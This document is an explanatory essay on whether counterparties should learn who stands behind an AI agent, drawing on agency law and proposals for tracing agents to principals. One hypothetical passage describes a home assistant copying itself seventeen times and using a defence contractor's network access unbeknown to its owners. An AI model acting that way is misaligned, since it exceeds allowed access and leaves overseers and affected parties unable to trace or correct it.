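# Should counterparties always be told which human or firm stands behind an AI agent?

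## What a counterparty may not know about an AI agent

An AI agent is software that acts for a person or a firm with little or no human review of each step. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which compares products and buys goods through a web browser. Other AI agents negotiate prices, answer customers or publish text. People dealing with an agent often see only an email signature or an account name, and lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much more these people should learn. The same question arose with human agents long before software, and the common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and other countries with English legal roots) has settled terms for it.

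Suppose a small workshop that makes parts for industrial pumps receives an emailed order for 200 impellers, with delivery in three weeks and payment thirty days after the invoice. The part numbers are correct, and the email is signed "Purchasing". An AI agent wrote it for a dairy-equipment manufacturer that still owes the workshop money from last year. The workshop may not know that it is corresponding with software, that the writer is buying for someone else, or that the buyer is the manufacturer with the unpaid bill.

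The workshop can learn some of this without learning the rest. If the email ended "I am an AI purchasing assistant", the workshop would know it was dealing with software and could guess that the software was acting for someone, but it still wouldn't know who would pay the bill. If the email gave the manufacturer's full name but didn't mention the software, the workshop could look the manufacturer up in its ledger but would still think a clerk had written the email.

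People easily confuse rules about disclosing that an agent is AI with rules about disclosing who is behind it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act concerns telling people that they are interacting with AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) connects it to cases where an agent emails someone for its user and the recipient may not realise that an AI system is writing. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a similar norm for AI models. A model could still play a customer-support agent, but it would have to say that it is an AI if someone asked, "Are you a human?" An agent could comply with both without telling the counterparty whom it is acting for.

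A counterparty may not even know that it is dealing with an AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. This finding is based on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests of how the agents behave.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes bots that reserve restaurant tables in order to resell them. A restaurant may want to turn those bots away but accept a booking that an AI agent makes for a regular guest. To tell the two apart, it has to know whom the software is booking for, not just that it is dealing with software. AI companies already train their models to be honest, according to the paper, but have not yet treated naming the principal as part of honesty.

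### Principals, agents and counterparties

The principal is the human or firm an agent acts for, here the manufacturer. The counterparty, which legal texts call the third party, is the person or firm that deals with the agent, here the workshop. Agency law sorts principals by what the counterparty knows at the time of the deal.

| Principal | Does the counterparty know that the agent acts for someone? | Does it know for whom? | What the workshop believes |
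|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Yes | Yes | The manufacturer is buying through an agent |
| Unidentified | Yes | No | Some client of this agent is buying |
| Undisclosed | No | No | The writer is buying on its own account |

H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a page in a free online casebook, presents the same scheme as two yes-or-no questions, whether the counterparty knows there is an agent and whether it knows who the principal is. It marks the fourth combination, knowing who the principal is but not that there is an agent, as impossible.

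A seller who gives credit has to judge whether the buyer can pay, but cannot check the buyer's reputation or assets without knowing who the buyer is. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give this lack of information as the reason the law usually lets a counterparty hold a human agent personally liable on the contract when the principal is unidentified or undisclosed.

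The scheme applies to software with one adjustment. Someone who meets a human stranger may reasonably suppose that the stranger is buying for himself, but can't suppose this of a buyer known to be a program, because a program cannot be a party to a contract. When a counterparty learns that the writer is software, an undisclosed principal therefore normally becomes an unidentified one. The exception is a firm that openly runs an AI agent while secretly buying for a client, because the workshop then knows about the software but mistakes the firm for the buyer.

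Well before AI agents existed, a seller could have a name for the buyer behind an emailed order and still be unable to collect payment. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott recounts a 2006 American case, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*. A man emailed CSX, a railroad, to buy disused railcars for scrap, and said he was from "interstate demolition and recovery express". He took the cars apart in CSX's yard and carted them away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. Interstate Demolition no longer existed by the time of the lawsuit, so CSX sued Recovery Express, which had shared its office with him and given him an email address at its domain. The court ruled for Recovery Express, holding that a company does not authorise someone to buy railcars in its name just by giving him an email address.

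### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

American lawyers usually start from a summary of the case law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). It defines agency as a relationship of trust that two persons create by agreeing that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. It takes little to qualify as an agent. DeMott notes that even a minor can bind an adult principal to a contract that the minor could not make for himself or herself. But an agent must be a person, which in law includes companies and governments as well as humans, but not computer programs. A program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, it owns nothing with which to pay a debt, and the workshop cannot sue it.

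Desai and Riedl add two practical differences between software and human agents. Software does not consent to serve anyone; somebody builds it and somebody launches it. The law also deters misconduct by human agents with the threat of lost pay, damages and sometimes criminal penalties, but these threats do not deter a program.

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, considers an AI agent to be legally an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine. On this view, the user cannot escape liability for an unforeseen malfunction by comparing the program to an employee who was acting for his own purposes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the American states, takes the same approach. It defines the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes such an agent as a machine and a tool. DeMott was considering programs that transact within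 limits set by their programmers, so this view fits less well for agents that choose their own steps.

This position may not last. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, but points out that the Restatement calls programs instruments only "at present". Some scholars Kolt cites think the Restatement is already mistaken. They argue that agency law has always dealt with agents who use discretion and stray from their instructions. Simon Chesterman, also cited there, objects that agency law stops being useful in the most troublesome cases, where an AI agent acts beyond its authority. A principal is not liable for such acts, so treating the software as a true agent presumes that the software itself can bear responsibility for them.

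In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal entity instead, the "algorithmic corporation". It would have human owners and AI managers, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Under present law, the workshop still has to find a human or an existing firm.

### Who stands behind the agent

At least four parties could count as standing behind the impeller order. The user is the purchasing manager who typed the request. The operator configures and runs this particular agent, and may be the manufacturer or a consultancy that handles the manufacturer's purchasing. The provider built the agent and supplies it under its own name. The model developer trained the language model the agent runs on. One company may fill several of these roles.

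The manufacturer is the principal, since the agent buys for it. Other cases are less clear. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent whose platform secretly instructs it to favour certain sellers, so it works partly for the shopper and partly for the platform. Chan and colleagues would allow an agent to be linked to people other than its user, such as an insurer that takes on some of the responsibility for the agent's actions. An agent may also serve several principals at once.

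Arbel and colleagues imagine a harder case. A home assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and the copies consult agents that run on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits the household because its network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the programs no longer exist, and no company claims the one that approved the change. Arbel and colleagues call the task of tying each AI action to a human principal "thin identification" and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

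### Linking a principal and revealing one

Even when it is clear who the principal is, someone can record their identity without telling the workshop. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which means verifying an identity and then linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions. They stress that the link does not make the identity public. They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a person through a registry without showing other drivers the person's name. The keeper of such a record could disclose it only to authorised parties, for instance for a lawsuit, or could tell the workshop only that a real person is responsible.

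He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system on this pattern. One government agency knows who the person is, and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. To learn the name, a legal authority must compel both agencies to disclose what they know. The system does not reveal the name to trading partners. Some of the researchers work for bodies that help run the system, but they acknowledge that a state with power over both agencies can always identify the principal.

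So it matters who would learn the principal's name under a disclosure rule. A court can order someone to produce the name after a deal has gone wrong, and a regulator might hold it from the start, but only disclosure to the workshop can affect whether it ships the parts.

Tracing an order back takes two steps, from the act to the agent and from the agent to the principal, and different parties hold the evidence for each. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the party receiving an agent's messages sees what the agent does, while the company hosting the model sees which account is paying for it. Neither can connect the agent's actions to the account alone. Even a complete chain may end at a straw principal, a real person or company whose name hides the one in control. In that case, He and colleagues accept, their system would identify a specific legal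 person who is not the responsible one.

### What accountability could mean

Accountability can mean having someone to sue. If nobody pays for the impellers, the workshop needs a person or company that a court can order to pay and that has the assets to do so. The workshop needs to know who that is only once the payment is late.

A counterparty may also not know how to get the agent stopped. If an agent sends a workshop the same order four hundred times overnight, the workshop wants somebody to switch the agent off and hardly cares who the principal is. Chocron and colleagues note that the company hosting the model could warn the account holder, or suspend or cut off the account, though their method does not cover agents that run entirely on the operator's own machines.

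It can also mean information before the deal. If the workshop had known about the old debt, it would have asked for payment in advance, and a lawsuit months later does not restore that choice.

He and colleagues argue that only a reliable path from an action to a legal principal carries legal force. They write that someone can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue, that a bad reputation does not compensate the injured party, and that no safeguard blocks every harm. This is convincing as a point about remedies, but it leaves open what a seller should know before agreeing, because a seller who would have refused the order had they known who the buyer was has little use for a claim against a buyer who cannot pay.

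There are four views on what the rule should be. The first is that the law needs no general duty to disclose, because existing rules on hidden principals protect counterparties well enough. The second is that the counterparty should always learn the principal's name before the deal. The third, a middle position, is that every AI agent should be traceable to its principal, but the counterparty should learn the name only if a court or another authority orders its release. The fourth is that the principal should be allowed to stay hidden as long as someone else, such as the provider or an insurer, is responsible for what the agent does.

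## The view that no general duty is needed: how the law treats hidden principals

The case against a general duty to disclose starts from the fact that a seller who wants to know whose order it is filling can ask, and can refuse to ship until it is told. English judges have enforced contracts for hidden principals since at least the eighteenth century, and American judges follow the same rule. Brokers and shipping agents have long traded under it. A seller who deals with such an agent can sue the agent, and often the principal too once the principal is known. A duty to name the principal in every deal would burden the many sellers who do not mind who the buyer is, for the sake of a few who do and who could have asked for the name or put a term about it in the contract.

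### Why merchants kept quiet

Dempster (2022), in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine*, traces the practice of acting for a hidden principal to the factor, an agent who received goods from a distant merchant and usually sold them in his own name. In 1785 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice who brought much of the merchants' custom into the common law, described part of the law on hidden principals as "long settled". Judges' remarks in an 1825 case suggest that the common law had accepted the rule before 1729.

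The early judgments do not explain why factors kept quiet about their principals, so Dempster's reasons are informed guesses. One is hostility to foreigners. A statute in force from 1392 to 1627 restricted foreign merchants' trade in England, and a local trader could get round it by posing as the owner of the goods. Another is that a London buyer could deal far more easily with a London factor than with a merchant overseas, so the buyer looked to the factor alone and had little need to know the merchant's name. Factors also risked losing customers, since a buyer who learned the merchant's name could go straight to the merchant next time.

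Brokers today have the same worry about their customers. Clients have their own reasons to stay hidden. A seller may raise the price for a buyer known to be rich or in a hurry, as developers who assemble land know, and a competitor may work out a firm's plans from what it buys. Some of these motives are less respectable than others, and a general freedom to stay hidden protects people evading a trade ban as well as brokers guarding a client list.

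Dempster gives two replies to the complaint that secrecy cheats the counterparty. The first is that the counterparty loses only the chance of a better bargain, because nobody holds it to terms it did not accept. The second is that a hidden buyer could get the same result without an agent, by arranging for someone to buy the goods on their own account and resell them to the buyer. Both replies are about price, but a seller on credit has a different worry, whether the buyer will pay. The rules on who owes the money address that worry.

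### Who is a party to the contract

The Restatement, the American summary of the case law, sets out in three sections who is a party to a contract that an agent makes for a principal. Under section 6.01, if the principal is disclosed, the contract is between the principal and the counterparty, and the agent is not a party unless the agent and the counterparty agree otherwise. Under section 6.02, if the principal is unidentified, the agent is a party alongside the principal, with the same exception. Under section 6.03, if the principal is undisclosed, the agent is a party, and so is the principal unless the contract excludes it.

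An agent therefore does not escape personal liability by admitting to having a client while withholding the client's name. The New York Appellate Digest's *Agent for Partially Disclosed Principal Is Personally Liable on the Contract* reports a case in which the evidence showed, at best, that the other side knew a man named Sussman was acting for someone but not for whom. The court held Sussman personally liable. ("Partially disclosed" is the older term for an unidentified principal.) English courts are slower to hold such an agent liable and look to what the contract and the circumstances show the parties intended. When the counterparty knows of no principal at all, the agent is liable because, as H2O puts it, the counterparty thought she was contracting with the very person who now claims to be only an agent.

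English lawyers usually start from five points that Lord Lloyd set out in *Siu Yin Kwan v Eastern Insurance* (1994), an appeal from Hong Kong to the Privy Council in London. *Siu Yin Kwan and another v. Eastern Insurance Co. Ltd*, in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, recounts that the Barquentine Osprey capsized in Repulse Bay during a typhoon in September 1983. The representatives of two crew members won $242,000 in damages against the employer, the company that owned the vessel. The insurance policy named the company's agent but not the company. The Privy Council held that the company could still claim on the policy as an undisclosed principal. Insurance is a hard test for the doctrine of undisclosed principals, because an insurer is entitled to know every material fact about the risk before accepting it.

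The Court of Appeal's *Berge Bulk Shipping PTE Ltd v Taumata Plantations Limited & Ors* (2025) quotes the five points in full. The first is that an undisclosed principal may sue and be sued on a contract that the agent made on its behalf and within the agent's actual authority. Actual authority is the power the principal gave the agent, whereas apparent authority is power that a counterparty infers from something the principal has said or done. A counterparty who had never heard of the principal cannot have made that inference.

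The agent must also have intended to act for the principal when making the contract. Otherwise, an agent who bought for himself could later present the deal as someone else's.

Lord Lloyd's third point is that the agent may also sue and be sued, though the agent cannot always keep the principal's identity secret while doing so. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Family Food Court (a firm) v Seah Boon Lock and Another* (2008), a man who ran a chain of duck-rice stalls sued a food court for ending his licence early. It emerged at trial that he might not own the business at that stall. The trial judge let him recover as the agent of an undisclosed principal and thought it unnecessary to identify that principal. The appeal judges upheld his win on the simpler ground that he had contracted for himself, and they rejected the idea of a principal whom nobody could identify. They said that an agent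 who claims damages for a hidden principal's losses must say who the principal is.

Fourth, the counterparty is protected against surprise because any defence it has against the agent also works against the principal. Suppose the workshop buys $10,000 of steel from a dealer who already owes it $4,000, and intends to pay the difference. If a steel mill then reveals that the dealer was selling on its behalf and demands the full price, the workshop can still deduct the $4,000 and pay $6,000. Lord Mansfield allowed such a deduction in 1785.

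Finally, the contract may exclude a hidden principal, expressly or by implication, and the surrounding circumstances may show that the agent was the only person on that side of the deal. A counterparty who cares about identity can therefore use the contract to protect itself without a general duty to disclose. Matheson's *Understanding the Agency Relationship and Potential for Contracting with an Undisclosed Principal*, a law firm's note, recommends a standard "no-agency" term. The firm had advised on a contract that lacked one and had concluded that an undisclosed principal could enforce the contract. Such a term suits businesses with lawyers and standard terms, but a small workshop that accepts orders by email is unlikely to have thought of it.

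English and American law differ on whether the counterparty must choose whom to pursue. When the United Kingdom's Supreme Court approved Lord Lloyd's summary in 2018, Lord Sumption added that the counterparty must choose irrevocably between the agent and the undisclosed principal. Under section 6.09 of the Restatement, winning a judgment against one does not release the other, and only payment reduces what the other owes. State law varies between these positions. Saylor Academy reports in an open textbook that in many states the counterparty may switch from one to the other at any time before collecting on the judgment.

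### One unpaid bill, three states of disclosure

Suppose the workshop sells impellers for $100,000 on credit to a human broker, who is buying for the dairy-equipment manufacturer with its authority. The workshop delivers, the manufacturer defaults, and the broker has $30,000 in assets.

If the broker named the manufacturer at the time, the workshop can sue the manufacturer for $100,000 but has no claim against the broker. It cannot collect any of the broker's $30,000, even if the manufacturer has no money.

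If the broker said only that he was buying for a client, the workshop can sue both the broker and the client for the full $100,000 under the Restatement. It can collect no more than $100,000 in total, and at most $30,000 of that from the broker, because that is all he has.

If the broker said nothing about a client, the workshop can sue him for $100,000 at once, and it can sue the manufacturer for the same sum once it learns of the manufacturer's role. After that, the result depends on the rule about choosing between them. The table shows what the workshop could collect if the manufacturer had no money left, and if it had $50,000. It ignores legal costs and competing creditors, including the broker, who can ask the manufacturer to repay whatever he had to pay.

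| State of disclosure | Who owes the $100,000 | Workshop collects if the manufacturer has nothing | Workshop collects if the manufacturer has $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Manufacturer | $0 | $50,000 |
| Unidentified (Restatement) | Manufacturer and broker | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Undisclosed (Restatement) | Manufacturer and broker | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Undisclosed (English rule) | Manufacturer or broker, as the workshop chooses | $30,000 | $50,000 |

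The broker's silence does not reduce what the workshop can collect, as long as the workshop chooses well under the English rule and learns of the manufacturer in time. If it never learns of the manufacturer, it can collect only the broker's $30,000. The best argument for leaving the law alone is that a seller who thought it was dealing with the broker gets the debtor it bargained for, and may get a second one.

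The workshop would have demanded payment in advance if it had known who the buyer was, and the table leaves this out. A claim on a broker with $30,000 is a poor substitute for payment in advance.

### When the agent had no authority

Suppose now that the broker named the manufacturer as the buyer but had no power to commit it. The manufacturer then owes nothing, and the broker is not a party to the contract, because he made it in someone else's name. The common law still protects the seller through the implied warranty of authority. Anyone who claims to contract for another person implicitly promises that he has the power to do so. Ham, in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, names *Collen v Wright* (1857) as the foundational case and notes that even an agent who honestly believed he had authority is liable.

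Section 6.10 of the Restatement measures damages by what the counterparty lost, including the benefit it expected from the principal's performance. If the workshop still has the impellers and can sell them elsewhere for only $85,000, it can claim the $15,000 shortfall from the broker, who has enough to pay. If the manufacturer was insolvent and would never have paid, the lack of authority cost the workshop much less, and Ham notes that it may then recover only its out-of-pocket losses. The agent is not liable if the principal later approves the contract, if the agent warned the counterparty that he was giving no warranty of authority, or if the counterparty knew that the agent lacked authority.

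The warranty covers only the agent's authority. As Saylor Academy explains, the agent does not promise that the principal will keep to the deal. So the workshop gets nothing from the broker in the table's first row, where he had full authority and the manufacturer failed to pay. A broker who hides the agency altogether gives no warranty of authority, since he does not claim to act for anyone, but he owes the whole price as a party to the contract.

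An agent may also have some authority and exceed it. Suppose the manufacturer had privately told the broker to spend no more than $80,000, and the broker agreed to $100,000 without mentioning a client. On Lord Lloyd's first point, the manufacturer is not liable because the purchase fell outside the broker's actual authority, so the workshop has a claim only against the broker. American law protects the workshop better. Under section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a counterparty would reasonably have assumed had it known about the principal. The same section makes a principal liable to a counterparty who justifiably relied on the agent and lost by it, if the principal knew what the agent was doing and that it might lead others to change their position, but took no reasonable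 steps to warn them.

A disclosed or unidentified principal can ratify an unauthorised contract, meaning approve it afterwards, and the contract then takes effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901) the House of Lords, then England's highest court, held that an undisclosed principal cannot ratify. *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989) sets out the facts. Keighley, Maxsted authorised an agent named Roberts to buy wheat at a set price. Roberts could not get it at that price, so he signed a contract in his own name to buy from Durant at a higher one. Keighley, Maxsted accepted the purchase and told Roberts to arrange delivery. The price of wheat then fell, the buyers backed out, and Durant, who had to sell for less, sued Keighley, Maxsted for the loss.

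Durant won in the court below. Lord Collins reasoned that approving a purchase afterwards is equivalent to ordering it beforehand, and that Roberts's silence would have made no difference if Keighley, Maxsted had ordered beforehand. All eight judges in the House of Lords disagreed, each in a separate opinion. Several feared fraud. Letters and instructions can prove an agency that exists on the day of the contract, but an agent could invent or drop a private intention to buy for someone else as the market moved. *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant*, an online case summary, quotes one judge describing such an intention as "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor". Others reasoned that a person who ratifies takes a place in the contract that the agent has already announced, and Roberts had not announced one.

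Rochvarg thinks the decision was wrong. It released a hidden principal who had approved the purchase, and the seller could not recover its loss from them, even though lawyers generally present the rule as one that denies hidden principals a privilege. American courts had almost universally adopted the same rule by the time Rochvarg wrote, but the current Restatement has since departed from it. Under section 4.03, a person may ratify an act if the actor "acted or purported to act" as that person's agent, so a principal can ratify even if the agent never mentioned having one. The section still excludes acts by someone who neither was nor claimed to be the person's agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a lawsuit over an unauthorised advertising text message in which the federal appeals court applied the section and held, for that reason,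 that the defendants could not ratify the sender's act.

### Whether the doctrine makes sense

Two people normally make a contract by each showing the other an intention to be bound. A seller who has never heard of the principal cannot have shown the principal that intention. This difficulty has troubled lawyers for well over a century, and the best-known attack on the undisclosed-principal doctrine is *Undisclosed Principal—His Rights and Liabilities* (Ames, 1909). Ames wanted lawyers to treat the doctrine as an anomaly and base no further rules on it, though he did not expect the courts to abandon it.

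Ames's argument starts with a sale on credit in which A sells goods to B, who is secretly buying for C. Both A and B have declared that ownership passes to B, and A cannot sell the same goods to C at the same moment. A court that lets A sue C for the price is therefore enforcing a sale that did not take place. Ames also objected to letting C, the principal, sue A, because A meant to take on one obligation, to B, and the doctrine adds a second one to a stranger. Ames quoted the jurist Frederick Pollock, who wrote that no legal system outside England and America let one person sue another on a contract "not really made with the person suing". Ames found that German, French and Spanish law allowed neither A nor C to sue the other directly.

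Ames also described *Scrimshire v Alderton* (1743), in which a merchant sued a buyer who had paid the merchant's bankrupt factor instead of him. The judge told the jury to find for the merchant, but the jurors found for the buyer, and did so again each time he sent them back. At a second trial, a special jury also defied the judge, explaining that the buyer owed the factor and the factor owed the merchant. Ames took this to show that businessmen rejected the doctrine. Dempster doubts that the principal was undisclosed, and thinks the jurors may simply have pitied a buyer who faced paying twice. The case is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the doctrine grew out of commercial custom.

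Ames wanted to reach much the same results in a different way. The agent would hold the benefit of the contract in trust for the principal, who could make the agent sue the counterparty for it. A principal already has a duty to protect the agent from liabilities that the agent properly incurs, and a court could let an unpaid seller enforce that duty in the agent's place. The two schemes differ when the principal has already given the agent the money and the agent has spent it. Under Ames's scheme, the principal's duty has ended, so the seller cannot recover from the principal. The ordinary English rule, as Ames read it, would usually make the principal pay again.

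Ames's scheme would let the principal stay as hidden as before. The continental systems he admired, where only the agent was liable, also let principals stay hidden. His criticism is about who may sue whom, so a lawyer could accept all of it and still see no need for a duty to disclose.

Defenders of the doctrine have tried to show that the counterparty does consent to a contract with the hidden principal. Lord Lindley, one of the judges in *Keighley, Maxsted*, reasoned that such a contract really belongs to the hidden principal, even though it is in the agent's name. He added that middlemen are useful and that most people who deal through them do not care whether a principal exists. Tan Cheng-Han built on this idea in 2004, arguing that the counterparty in an ordinary commercial contract implicitly agrees to deal with both the agent and any principal the agent has. On this view, the hidden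 principal is a genuine party to the contract.

Dempster objects that Tan's theory requires the counterparty to believe two contradictory things, that the agent is acting for himself and that he may be acting for another. The theory also accounts only for the counterparty's side, since a principal who stays hidden has shown the counterparty no intention to be bound. Dempster grants, without testing it, that most commercial parties are indifferent to who is behind a deal, but denies that indifference amounts to agreement. The first objection seems too strong. A seller can believe that a broker is buying for himself and still accept, as a general condition of trade, that he might not be. But the seller has to know how the trade works, and although a wheat merchant in 1901 probably did, a householder selling a car probably does not.

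Barnett (1987), in *Squaring Undisclosed Agency Law with Contract Theory*, finds fault with contract theory rather than with the doctrine of undisclosed agency. If a contract is a promise from one person to another, it seems absurd that a stranger can enforce it. Barnett instead treats a contract as a consensual transfer of rights, and describes a "triangular flow of rights" among the three parties. The seller consents to give the agent certain rights, the agent has already consented to acquire such rights for the principal, and the principal has consented to be liable for what the agent agrees to. Each link rests on consent, even though the seller and the principal never communicated. Barnett concludes that most of the law in this area is sound, and that judges had developed good rules despite a poor theory.

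This account is most persuasive for rights that the seller would have let the agent pass on, such as a right to 200 impellers or to their price. It is less persuasive where the seller wanted to deal with that agent in particular, but in those cases Lord Lloyd's fifth point already allows a court to exclude the principal.

Dempster finds none of the theories he examines convincing, including the view that the principal supplies the payment and the view that the doctrine is an early form of assignment. He would accept the rule as an exception that exists for historical reasons. Lord Sumption said in 2018 that the doctrine survives "on account of its antiquity rather than its coherence". That weakens any argument for secrecy that rests on the rule's age. Merchants developed the doctrine for dealings with factors, whom other merchants could suspect of selling for somebody else. Courts have since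 applied it to land, theatre tickets and a Jaguar sports car. In a 2018 New Zealand case, it gave the police a contractual right to enter a storage unit that an undercover officer had rented. The practical case for the doctrine has to rest on what it does for the counterparty.

### The price of silence

An agent is liable on a contract unless he names the principal, which normally frees him from it. Desai and Riedl explain this liability by the counterparty's lack of information, but it also affects how the agent behaves. In the example, the broker could have reduced his exposure from $100,000 to nothing by naming the manufacturer in one line of an email. If he prefers to keep his client secret, he has good reason to check its finances or ask for the money in advance. The risk of default falls first on him, and he can judge it better than the workshop, which doesn't know who the client is.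 As Ames pointed out, he is entitled to repayment from the manufacturer, but he can recover only what the manufacturer can pay.

The protection fails when the agent has no money and the counterparty cannot prove that there was a principal. In *Berge Bulk*, the New Zealand company TPT Shipping chartered two vessels to carry timber to India. It gave the vessels' operator letters of indemnity, in which it promised to cover any loss from unloading the cargo without the usual documents. TPT Shipping became insolvent, and the operator tried to hold three timber exporters liable as TPT Shipping's undisclosed principals. Over five years, 555 of TPT Shipping's 873 charters had carried these exporters' logs.

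The Court of Appeal held that the operator did not have even a good arguable case. A company that signs in its own name is presumed to be acting for itself, and a court will infer agency from conduct only if nothing but agency would explain it. The decisive evidence was correspondence between the exporters and their own agents. According to a 2005 letter to the exporters, TPT Shipping would charter vessels, the risks of chartering would be "ring fenced", and the exporters would not have to cover TPT Shipping's losses beyond the agreed rates. TPT Shipping had therefore chartered the vessels on its own account, so the operator's claim was against TPT Shipping, which was insolvent.

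Under the common law, an agent may withhold the principal's identity from the counterparty because the agent is liable on the contract. That liability protects the counterparty only if the agent can owe a debt, which an AI agent cannot, and only up to the amount the agent can pay.

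## Hidden principals in court: when the deal stood and when it fell

Several sellers who would have refused the hidden buyer at any price have gone to court to undo the sale. They have mostly lost when the buyer's agent merely kept quiet, but they have a much better chance when the agent lied about whom he was buying for. None of these cases involved an AI agent, but they are the closest guidance available for a workshop that asks an AI agent who its client is.

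### Agents who kept quiet

In New York, the Kelly company needed asphalt blocks for a pavement, and the seller, Barber, was a competitor. Kelly's president suspected that Barber would not quote him a price, although it had never refused him, so he bought through Booth, who placed the order in his own name and paid with Kelly's money. The blocks were unfit for sale. When Kelly sued for damages, Barber kept the money and replied that it would never have sold the blocks had it known Kelly was the buyer.

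In *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.* (1914), Judge Cardozo rejected Barber's argument that its mistake about the buyer left no real contract. He answered that the contract had the necessary parties, because Barber had meant to deal with Booth and did. Booth was personally liable, so Barber also got whatever it had hoped for from his character and means. Cardozo reasoned that a buyer's private expectation of assigning a contract later would not undo it, and neither did Booth's private intention to buy for Kelly.

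Cardozo also rejected Barber's argument because it would have made the contract depend on what Kelly's president privately believed Barber would do. Booth had said nothing false, since nobody had asked him anything. Cardozo left open what would happen if an agent, when asked, denied that he was acting for someone else. Such a contract might be voidable for fraud, meaning that the deceived party could cancel it, but he did not decide whether the lie would always be serious enough to justify that once the parties had performed.

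Barber was not a very sympathetic seller, because it had never objected to Kelly before the sale and did so afterwards to avoid paying for bad blocks. But two English judges enforced sales even where the seller's objection was genuine and the hidden buyer knew about it.

In *Nash v Dix* (1898), the trustees of a Congregational chapel refused to sell it to a Roman Catholic committee that wanted to worship there. The committee arranged for Nash, who managed a mineral-water company, to buy the chapel and resell it to them for £100 more than he paid. The trustees thought he wanted it for his company. When they learned the truth, they refused to complete the sale, but Mr Justice North ordered them to go through with it. Nash had not lied, and North held that he was buying for himself in order to resell, not as the committee's agent. Because Nash legally had no principal, a duty to name principals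 would not have helped the trustees. The case supports Dempster's point that a hidden buyer can get the same result through a resale.

In *Dyster v Randall* (1926), Dyster wanted some building land but knew that the developers distrusted him and would not sell to him. A friend acted as his agent and bought it without mentioning his name. Mr Justice Lawrence ordered the developers to complete the sale. He held that silence about the real buyer of land is not a misrepresentation, even if the buyer knows that his name would end the negotiations. He made an exception for contracts in which personal considerations are material, but a developer selling a plot mainly wants the price.

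The Colorado Supreme Court let a deal stand despite far more elaborate concealment in *Rocky Mountain Exploration, Inc. v. Davis Graham & Stubbs LLP* (2018). Rocky Mountain had sold four fifths of its interest in some North Dakota oil and gas leases to another company, Tracker. Tracker offered to buy the rest, but Rocky Mountain thought the price too low, and the two fell out. A third company, Lario, then agreed with Tracker to buy the remaining interest and pass three quarters of it on to Tracker, without telling Rocky Mountain. Tracker's law firm drafted many of the sale documents and stripped the metadata from anything that came from Tracker. It hosted both closings on the same day, in separate conference rooms. In emails to Rocky Mountain, Lario called the firm its own lawyer, and the firm did not correct this. Tracker later resold its interests at a substantial profit.

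Rocky Mountain sued, and only the law firm was still a defendant when the case reached the state's highest court. The judges ruled for the firm by four votes to two. The majority found that this conduct was not definite enough to count as a statement that Lario was buying alone, because an agent for a hidden principal may have its own lawyer or share one with the principal. The majority also held that the firm had no duty to reveal Tracker's role. If lawyers had such a duty, they reasoned, nobody could do business through undisclosed principals, a practice Colorado had allowed for a century.

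Justice Márquez, dissenting, thought the majority had made up a new requirement. She argued that any combination of words and conduct that creates an untrue or misleading impression is a false representation, and that a jury should have decided whether the firm had created one. Her argument is stronger than the majority's. Lario had asked for Rocky Mountain's permission to use the firm, the firm then declined to act for Lario because of its ties to Tracker, and everyone on the buyer's side let the seller keep believing that the firm represented Lario. That is hard to call mere silence. Still, a false belief about whom the firm represented is quite different from a false belief that the buyer had no partner, and the second belief was the one that mattered.

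### Agents who lied

Mr Justice North, who made the chapel trustees sell, refused to enforce another sale in the same year. In *Archer v Stone* (1898), the seller asked the buyer whether he was buying for a man named Smith, and the buyer falsely said no. North held that a buyer cannot enforce a contract if he lied about any part of it and the lie led the owner to make a deal the owner would not otherwise have made. It did not matter that the lie was about the buyer's identity rather than the property or the price.

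Section 6.11(4) of the Restatement lets a counterparty cancel a contract made for an undisclosed principal if two conditions are met. The agent must have falsely represented that he was not acting for a principal, and the principal or the agent must have had notice that the counterparty would not have dealt with this principal. The Colorado Supreme Court explains that a person has notice of a fact if they know it or have reason to know it.

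Even a seller who has caught the agent lying can lose on the second condition. The Colorado judges cite *Hirsch v Silberstein*, a 1967 Pennsylvania case in which the agent may well have denied acting for anyone. The sale stood because nothing showed that the sellers would have refused the real buyers. The Restatement's official comment explains that the rule is narrow because most people decide whether to make a deal based on the price, the other terms and the likelihood that the other side will perform. A seller who regrets the deal after learning who the buyer was often just wishes he had charged more.

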